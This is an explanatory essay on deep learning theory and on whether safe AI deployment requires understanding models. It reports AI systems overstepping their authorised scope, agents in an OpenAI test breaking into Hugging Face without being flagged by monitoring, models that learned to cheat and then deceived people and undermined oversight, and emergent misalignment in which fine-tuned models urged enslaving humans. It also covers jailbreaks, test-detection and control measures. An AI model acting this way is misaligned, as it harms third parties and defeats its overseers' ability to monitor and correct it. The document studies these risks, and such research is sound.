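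Barak, once an outsider to the field, by 2026 described himself as a member of OpenAI's alignment team as well as a Harvard professor. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he argued that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment, though he warned that he had left out his hedges. This is consistent with his 2019 statement that the field "desperately needed" better theory, because he was then discussing why training works, while interpretability concerns what a finished model is doing.

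### What physicists and mathematicians found

In October 2019 physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and computer scientists met in New York for a new conference called DeepMath. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* describes how they saw the subject. Yasaman Bahri of Google started by pushing a problem to an extreme, as physicists often do. Practitioners relied on special connections to carry information through very deep networks. Bahri and her colleagues found that even a network of 10,000 layers didn't need these connections if they chose the right starting values.

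The starting values matter so much because their effect compounds across layers. If each layer makes a signal 1% stronger, 10,000 layers multiply it by about 10⁴³, and if each makes it 1% weaker, it shrinks by a similar factor. The average multiplier therefore has to be almost exactly 1. To find starting values that achieve this, Bahri's team used a method from physics that replaces many separate influences with their average.

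Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Zhiyuan Li presented an even stranger result. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, but Arora and Li raised it exponentially and the networks still learned. Ioffe and Szegedy's algebra helps explain this for networks with normalisation. Doubling a layer's parameters halves its slopes. A step must then be twice as long to turn the parameters through the same angle, and because the slope is half as large, the learning rate must be four times as high. If the parameters keep growing, a rising rate can therefore have the same effect as a constant one.

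Two years before the meeting, Arora thought the field was very far from making progress on understanding. Afterward, he was "very pleasantly surprised by how much theory of deep learning has improved". Michael Elad of the Technion in Israel heard the same talks and said, "I think we are standing in front of a giant, dark monster." He doubted that methods borrowed from other problems would be enough.

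Physicists are still entering the field, and their verdicts are still mixed. In a talk abstract from January 2025, Zohar Ringel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem called theory "no match to practical breakthroughs" but said that it had steadily widened over the past decade. Ringel (2025) also saw a paradox in trying to analyse models built to solve problems that people could not analyse. Aarts (2026), in *Physics of Machine Learning*, told an audience in Japan that theoretical physicists should not be satisfied with a black-box algorithm.

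Some physicists who enter the field find that deep learning closely resembles their old subject. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, argues that the language of field theory is "unavoidable". A network with random starting values is a random function, and physicists use field theory to study such functions. As a network adds up the outputs of more independent neurons, the distribution of the total approaches a bell curve. A standard measure of the remaining difference is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so a value of 3 for one neuron becomes 0.03 for a hundred. Halverson studies these small differences much as physicists study weak forces between particles. The mathematics is useful, but the physicist's vocabulary is convenient rather than necessary, since statisticians describe the same wide networks as Gaussian processes.

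Stephen Wolfram, who trained as a physicist and created Mathematica, also related machine learning to his earlier work. He has spent decades studying cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change according to simple local rules. In a 2024 essay on minimal models of machine learning, he wrote that surprisingly little is known about the field's foundations. He replaced the neural network with a grid of cells in which the rule could differ from place to place, then changed one rule at a time at random and kept the changes that did not make the output worse. The grids learned simple tasks, but he could find no readable plan in the results. He concluded that training picks out, from a vast supply of complicated behaviour, something that happens to do the job, rather than constructing a mechanism step by step, so there may be no general explanation of how a trained system works.

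Wolfram's models show that learning does not require neurons or gradient descent, but they are weaker evidence about what large networks contain. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, reuses an addition feature in different contexts, which is much more orderly than his account would suggest. He had also argued for decades that simple rules produce behaviour nobody can summarise, so that was the conclusion he was most likely to reach here.

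There are similar reasons to discount the physicists' optimism. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, the interviewer asked whether physicists have unique skills for studying large models or whether their move into AI companies is "just herd behavior". Roberts is not a neutral judge, since he is a physicist who co-wrote a textbook on deep learning theory. Physicists who tried the subject and left also give fewer lectures about it, so audiences hear more from those who stayed.

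### Visitors with access

Visitors to the places where people study these systems have also reached different verdicts. Steve Hsu, host of the podcast Manifold, visited FAR Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, while filming a documentary. There he interviewed Jesse Hoogland, who has degrees in theoretical physics and computer science. Hoogland's essay series *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* is much harsher than anything at DeepMath. He argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and takes the wrong limits. He prefers singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same function. For example, y = w₂w₁x is the same function for any w₁ and w₂ with the same product.

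The neuroscientists who commented on Anthropic's research and the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face were also outsiders with unusual access in 2026. Neither group complained of having too little material, and the investigators had more than they could read.

### Two meanings of "black box"

On 9 November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany gave a talk on existential risk at a university's AI Day. He asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI systems work. The options included mathematicians, employees of the big laboratories, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His answer slide read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!"

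James Henry, who calls himself an armchair AI researcher who works in his basement, was in the audience. He said nothing during the quiz because he agreed that nobody fully understands these systems. Later that day he gave a three-minute talk arguing that AI is not a black box. Henry (2026) replied the next day, in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, that the slide had combined the claim that "we can't look inside" with the claim that "we haven't finished understanding what we see".

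A few examples show that the two claims are independent.

| System | Can this person look inside? | Does anyone fully understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator, for its user | No | Yes |
| The network y = wx, for its trainer | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial chatbot, for its user | No | No |
| Model with public parameters, for anyone | Yes | No |

Henry looks inside a model by averaging its internal numbers over texts that contain an idea, doing the same for texts that don't, and subtracting the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 5) and (1, 5), the difference is (2, 0), which he treats as the idea's signature. He can then switch this pattern off and see how the model's behaviour changes. Nobody could do this with a system that was closed in the first sense, so Shoshany's slide could mislead an audience into thinking that such research is impossible.

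Shoshany was right about the second claim and about its importance. He said that people have a very limited understanding of what a network learns, and that tests cannot guarantee what its goals are if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Henry agrees with both points. He also notes that nobody fully understands a brain either. The quiz set an extreme standard, because "no one" would still be the correct answer to Shoshany's question if researchers could explain 90% of what a model does.

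Henry's reply is too reassuring in one respect. He calls incomplete understanding ordinary in a young field and dates the field, for language models, to the transformer paper of 2017. But in the 1990s people were already asking why large neural networks don't just memorise their data. He also mentions a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about the worm. This shows, as Henry says, that a system can be open to inspection without being understood. It also suggests that decades of inspection may not be enough, even for a network far smaller than a language model.

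People arguing in public about AI often use "black box" in the second sense, to mean a system whose workings are not understood. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* starts from the premise that people have developed technology largely by understanding how it works, and that AI is an exception because its developers train systems without knowing what mechanisms result. The fact that the parameters are visible does not answer this argument. LeCun's examples of steam engines and telescopes are a better reply, because they cast doubt on the premise about earlier technology.

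### What outsiders misjudge, and what they notice

Some outsiders have trusted old theory too much. In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued that the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, and that people would have to build in the important properties by hand. They based this on the trade-off that produces the textbook U-shaped error curve, which they said applied to neural networks as it did to everything else. With hindsight, Barak considers them completely wrong. People who call deep learning "simply statistics" make a related mistake when they assume they can tell what large networks will do because the equations are the same.

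Others dismiss the theory too quickly. One critic followed a harsh post with another called *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Newcomers can also mistake disagreement for an absence of knowledge. After reading a discussion on Reddit, the programmer Simon Willison remarked in *What is the SOTA explanation for why deep learning works?* (2022) that machine learning researchers have very little agreement on why their techniques work. He was right, but researchers can disagree about why batch normalisation works and still know that the first explanation for it was wrong.

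In *Takeaways from 3 years working in machine learning*, a self-described outsider wrote that it took three years to begin knowing the limits of their own knowledge "and maybe even having a feel for what nobody knows". They still could not say what machine learning research was for. In most sciences, they wrote, researchers build theories and gather data, and the data remain useful even if the theory fails. By comparison, a record score on a benchmark that everyone has since abandoned is much less durable.

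Outsiders have also asked good questions early. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote down four in 1995, after refereeing papers for NIPS:

1. Why don't neural networks with very many parameters overfit?
2. What is their effective number of parameters?
3. Why doesn't training end in a poor local minimum?
4. When should training stop?

Zhang's team made the first of the four questions famous 21 years later. Mikhail Belkin quoted the list in a comment on Barak's 2019 post and said all four still seemed fresh. Barak replied that some needed rephrasing, because even a good count of effective parameters would not explain generalisation by itself.

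*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, describes how commercial secrecy affects which problems people work on. In distillation, developers train a small model on a large one's outputs. Companies want to stop competitors from doing this to their models, and how to prevent it has become a research problem. The blogger would rather work on measuring uncertainty than on "how to resist sharing knowledge", and adds that secrecy about training data makes it harder to work out how the data affect a model's abilities. Employees of these companies may regard such secrecy as normal.

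At AI Day, Henry met a neuroscientist whose laboratory records electrical activity from 64 places on the scalp while people read sentences with and without grammatical errors. The difference between the average recordings for the two kinds of sentence is a signal called the P600. When the laboratory repeated the experiment without asking people questions about the sentences, the signal disappeared. This is a warning for Henry's research, because his method also relies on a difference between averages. If a signature depends on what the model has been asked to do, a researcher who finds it with one kind of prompt may wrongly expect it with another.

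### Advice to newcomers, and what entry costs

Simon and colleagues end their paper by inviting newcomers into the field. They say no particular academic background is necessary, and the only definite requirements are a firm grasp of undergraduate mathematics, familiarity with deep learning, and a desire to learn. They advise newcomers to run simple experiments often, try several problems before choosing one, and prefer a useful idea to a difficult theorem.

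Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that following their advice "may involve some swimming against the current of academia" and is not the way to get the most citations quickly. Conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity, and researchers feel pressure to add an engineering benefit to a scientific paper. Simon and colleagues tell newcomers to resist this pressure, since an improved score that has little to do with the finding usually weakens the paper without affecting practice. This advice is harder to follow for a student who needs publications to get a permanent job than for someone who already has one.

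They also believe that the barrier to entry could be much lower, because insiders have shared many of their intuitions without writing them down clearly. Their view is supported by how little computation some experiments need. The grokking network had about 400,000 parameters. If each training step covers 512 equations of five symbols and takes six operations per parameter per symbol, a million steps take about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. A laptop sustaining a trillion operations a second would finish in under two hours. Training Chinchilla took roughly 100 million times as much computation. Barak joked in 2019 that software had made experiments "so easy that even theoretical computer scientists can do it", although he also complained about the cloud computing charges on his credit card.

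Knowing which experiment to run is harder. Barak dropped an experiment from his 2019 post because Moritz Hardt told him that several people had already done something similar. A newcomer without such a contact might have spent months on it. Simon and colleagues tell people not to work alone, and say that talks convey a great deal that papers leave out. The tools they list as useful, including statistical physics and random matrix theory, also go well beyond most undergraduate courses.

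Better introductory texts could reduce these difficulties, and the group has set up a website for that purpose. But they would not give outsiders access to the parameters and training data of the largest commercial models. The claim therefore seems right for small experiments and partly right for theory. A good test would be whether established researchers use results from people who started with the group's materials and had no well-connected supervisor.

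## Whether safe use requires understanding

A newcomer who trains a small network on a laptop can safely leave its workings unexplained. A company that lets a model operate other people's computers has to decide beforehand whether it will do harm, and some researchers argue that nobody can decide this without understanding the model better. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended.
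2. Tests cover only some of the situations in which people will use the model.
3. Confidence about the other situations therefore has to come from knowledge of how the model works or of what its training does.

According to VandeHei and Allen, companies mostly test a model by giving it a task and watching what it does. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/n. So after 10,000 clean tests, the model might still misbehave in 3 conversations out of 10,000. For a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day, that is 30,000 a day. More tests would lower the figure, but only if they are a random sample of real use. They cannot show how the model behaves in kinds of situations that the testers left out.

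Amodei adds that tests are least reliable at detecting deception. He compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but isn't dependable. He says developers discover jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) only by trying them, and he hopes that looking inside models would let developers block whole classes of jailbreaks at once. He also warns that ordinary training might teach a model to appear well behaved. He therefore wants interpretability to work like an exam the model has never seen, and advises developers not to train models on what their interpretability tools show.

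He asks for much less than full understanding. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how extremely powerful systems work. In 2025 he opposed laws that would make companies scan their models, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He also conceded that there was no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real use.

Nguyen argues that measured performance may be enough for building more capable systems but not for aligning them, because capability concerns what a system can do, while alignment also concerns what it must not do. One correct proof shows that a model can prove a theorem, but a model could still cause harm after a thousand harmless conversations. People also have to decide which behaviour is unacceptable, and they cannot settle that with a benchmark.

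Nguyen also argues that malicious people will be able to train powerful models as costs fall. That is a real danger, but it gives this argument little support, because understanding one company's well-behaved model would not stop someone else from training a dangerous one.

### A model trained on insecure code

The best-known evidence that training can have unintended harmful effects is an experiment that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, these were 6,000 programming answers, each containing an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, recommended fraud to people who wanted money quickly, or named Hitler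 as an inspiring historical figure. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | None |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | About 20% |
| Secure code for the same requests | None |
| Insecure code that users had asked for to teach security | None |

The 20% is the higher of two published figures. It comes from eight questions the researchers selected, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

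Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, so training on programming was not enough to produce it. The teaching examples had the same flawed answers as the insecure ones but did not cause it either, so the flaws alone were not enough. Evans concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The model trained on insecure code refused malicious requests much more often than a jailbroken model did, so it had not simply lost its restraint.

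Evans's team found the effect by chance. Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and they had not expected them. Evans cited this survey in reply to the objection that the result was obvious. The commentary *on emergent misalignment* quotes one reader who said that a model deliberately trained to undermine people in one area would naturally do so in others. The survey is a good answer because people easily overestimate in hindsight what they would have predicted.

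Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and five other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make quick money with a list that began with robbing a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, even though the model learned only from scores and had no bad answers to imitate.

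These experiments show that training can have unintended harmful effects, but not how often this happens in normal development, because most of the training data were deliberately wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, they found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model already had a slight problem. In a more realistic case, models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but did not become broadly malicious.

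### Why the bad lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly influenced the bad behaviour was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

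They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its first training on large amounts of text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the car examples, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. On this account, emergent misalignment is a case of inductive bias, because training moves towards the broad solution, "be malicious", even though the narrow one, "give bad advice about cars", also fits the data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument from related research that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss.

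*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model received earlier. One of Wang's experiments is evidence against this. A version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and so had never learned to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the normal version after the same fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that researchers comparing datasets may have overlooked the effect of simple settings such as the learning rate.

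Nadaf tested the persona explanation on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a few directions in the model's activity that separated reckless speakers from careful ones. Removing these directions throughout training cut harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the model before fine-tuning caused it to give harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

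This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment does not show how to separate the broad lesson from the narrow one. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast that had persuaded Evans that intention matters. Models trained on the teaching examples gave harmful answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on plain insecure code. Nadaf worked alone and tested a single model, so the failure may not be general.

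Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues still described the cause as contested in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). Each explanation has support from different models, data and training methods, so nobody has been able to compare them fairly. The reported rates also depend on which questions researchers ask, which AI model grades the answers and where they set the threshold for "harmful". Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to compare eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. Their matched controls, trained on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no effect, so the phenomenon is not an artefact of the grading.

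Researchers can also reverse emergent misalignment without agreeing on its cause. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned model's misalignment rate down to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Someone who thinks measurement is enough for safe use could reasonably cite this as a case where an explanation wasn't needed.

### What the standard questions missed

Later results make such repairs look less complete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations, or trained the model on harmless conversations afterwards. They then asked the model the original eight questions, both in their normal form and in a format resembling the coding tasks.

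| Training of GPT-4o | Harmful answers, normal form | Harmful answers, coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

A developer who asked only the normal questions would have approved all three models. The later training helped a great deal, since 0.41% is far below 22.3%, but it did not remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the teaching examples, which had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on them gave almost no harmful answers to the normal questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

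This directly supports the claim that tests can miss whole kinds of situation. But Dubiński and colleagues found the problem by testing, without a theory of deep learning. They knew what was in the training data and guessed that questions resembling it would be risky. Knowledge of training can therefore be useful even if it is little more than a good record of the data. For a commercial model trained on trillions of words, few people could list the odd examples that might matter.

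Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal a problem before tests do. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Harmful answers first appeared when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the tests still showed no harmful answers. But the researchers had found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which of 2.1 million features to watch.

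### The case from medicine

Medicine is a good example of safe use without full understanding. Surgeons adopted ether within months of a public demonstration in Boston in 1846. For much of the twentieth century, many scientists thought that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later research pointed to proteins in those membranes, but the details are still in dispute. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Controlled trials supported its use from the 1950s, but researchers still disagree about how it works.

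Withholding lithium and anaesthetics until someone had explained how they work would have caused enormous suffering. Doctors manage the risks by measurement. Lithium becomes harmful at blood levels not far above the useful ones, so doctors test patients' blood regularly. An anaesthetist monitors the patient's breathing and heartbeat throughout an operation. Regulators require trials of a new drug even if its maker can explain how it works, because plausible explanations often turn out to be wrong, as the first explanation of batch normalisation did.

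Tests of behaviour have revealed serious problems in AI too. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could decide this without knowing why the model overstepped.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is less encouraging. It showed that models could do real damage outside the laboratory, which Amodei had lacked evidence for when he wrote his essay. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test in which its agents broke in, and its monitoring did not flag what they were doing. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish may not have been representative of how they use their models. Part of this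 failure had little to do with the science of deep learning, because a company can switch on its safeguards without a theory of neural networks.

### How far a model resembles a drug

Those who think AI needs to be better understood can reply that medical trials rely on the treatment staying the same. Lithium is the same substance today as it was in 1949, so doctors can still use the results of old trials. But OpenAI planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra about a month after Astra, and each new model can fail in new ways.

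The reply is weaker for a single version of a model. Its parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so testers can run identical copies millions of times, while no two patients are that similar. It is harder for a company to apply old results to a new version, or to a new use of the same one.

Medicine has a partial solution to this problem too. Manufacturers update flu vaccines in most years to match the viruses in circulation. Regulators accept each update without a full new trial because the manufacturing process stays the same and they know roughly how antibody levels relate to protection. AI developers have no comparable measurement that reliably tracks safety from one model to the next. Finding one would require some understanding of the models, but far less than a full explanation of what they do.

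Unlike lithium, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. And a drug mainly endangers the patient taking it, who can usually be told about the risks, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

The comparison with medicine therefore works well for a fixed model in a limited role, such as transcribing interviews for a person to check. Tests on realistic recordings can measure how often the model makes mistakes, and an unexpected mistake does little damage. The comparison works badly for a new agent that can act on the internet without supervision, because a single rare failure could harm many people and old test results may not apply.

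### Safety cases and layers of protection

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use. They described defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one need not cause a disaster. They did not ask for full understanding of these systems or recommend particular policies.

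Some researchers also want developers to make safety cases, an idea from older safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and deploy.

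A safety case does not have to explain how a model works. A developer might argue that the model lacks the skill to carry out a cyberattack, that it has no internet connection, that monitors would stop an attack in time, or that the model would not attempt one. Tests can support the claim about skill, and ordinary computer security can support the claim about the internet connection. The claim that the model would not attempt an attack depends most on understanding how the model works, for the reasons Amodei and Nguyen give. This claim also becomes more important as models become more skilled and people give them more access.

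On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In the meantime, OpenAI recommended that developers check training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour. It also recommended that they measure how often models recognise tests, and stop if the figure passes a set limit. The guidelines did not cover the use of models after training.

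Seven weeks later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their confinement to find weaknesses. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

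Using several layers of protection is a sensible response to partial ignorance, but the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose containment and monitoring each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss one action in 10,000. If the same skill defeats both, so that monitoring misses half of the actions that get past containment, both will miss one in 200. Developers can estimate this overlap by experiment, but only for the kinds of attack they think to try.

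In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator outside the company also examines the evidence. OpenAI says its decisions may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
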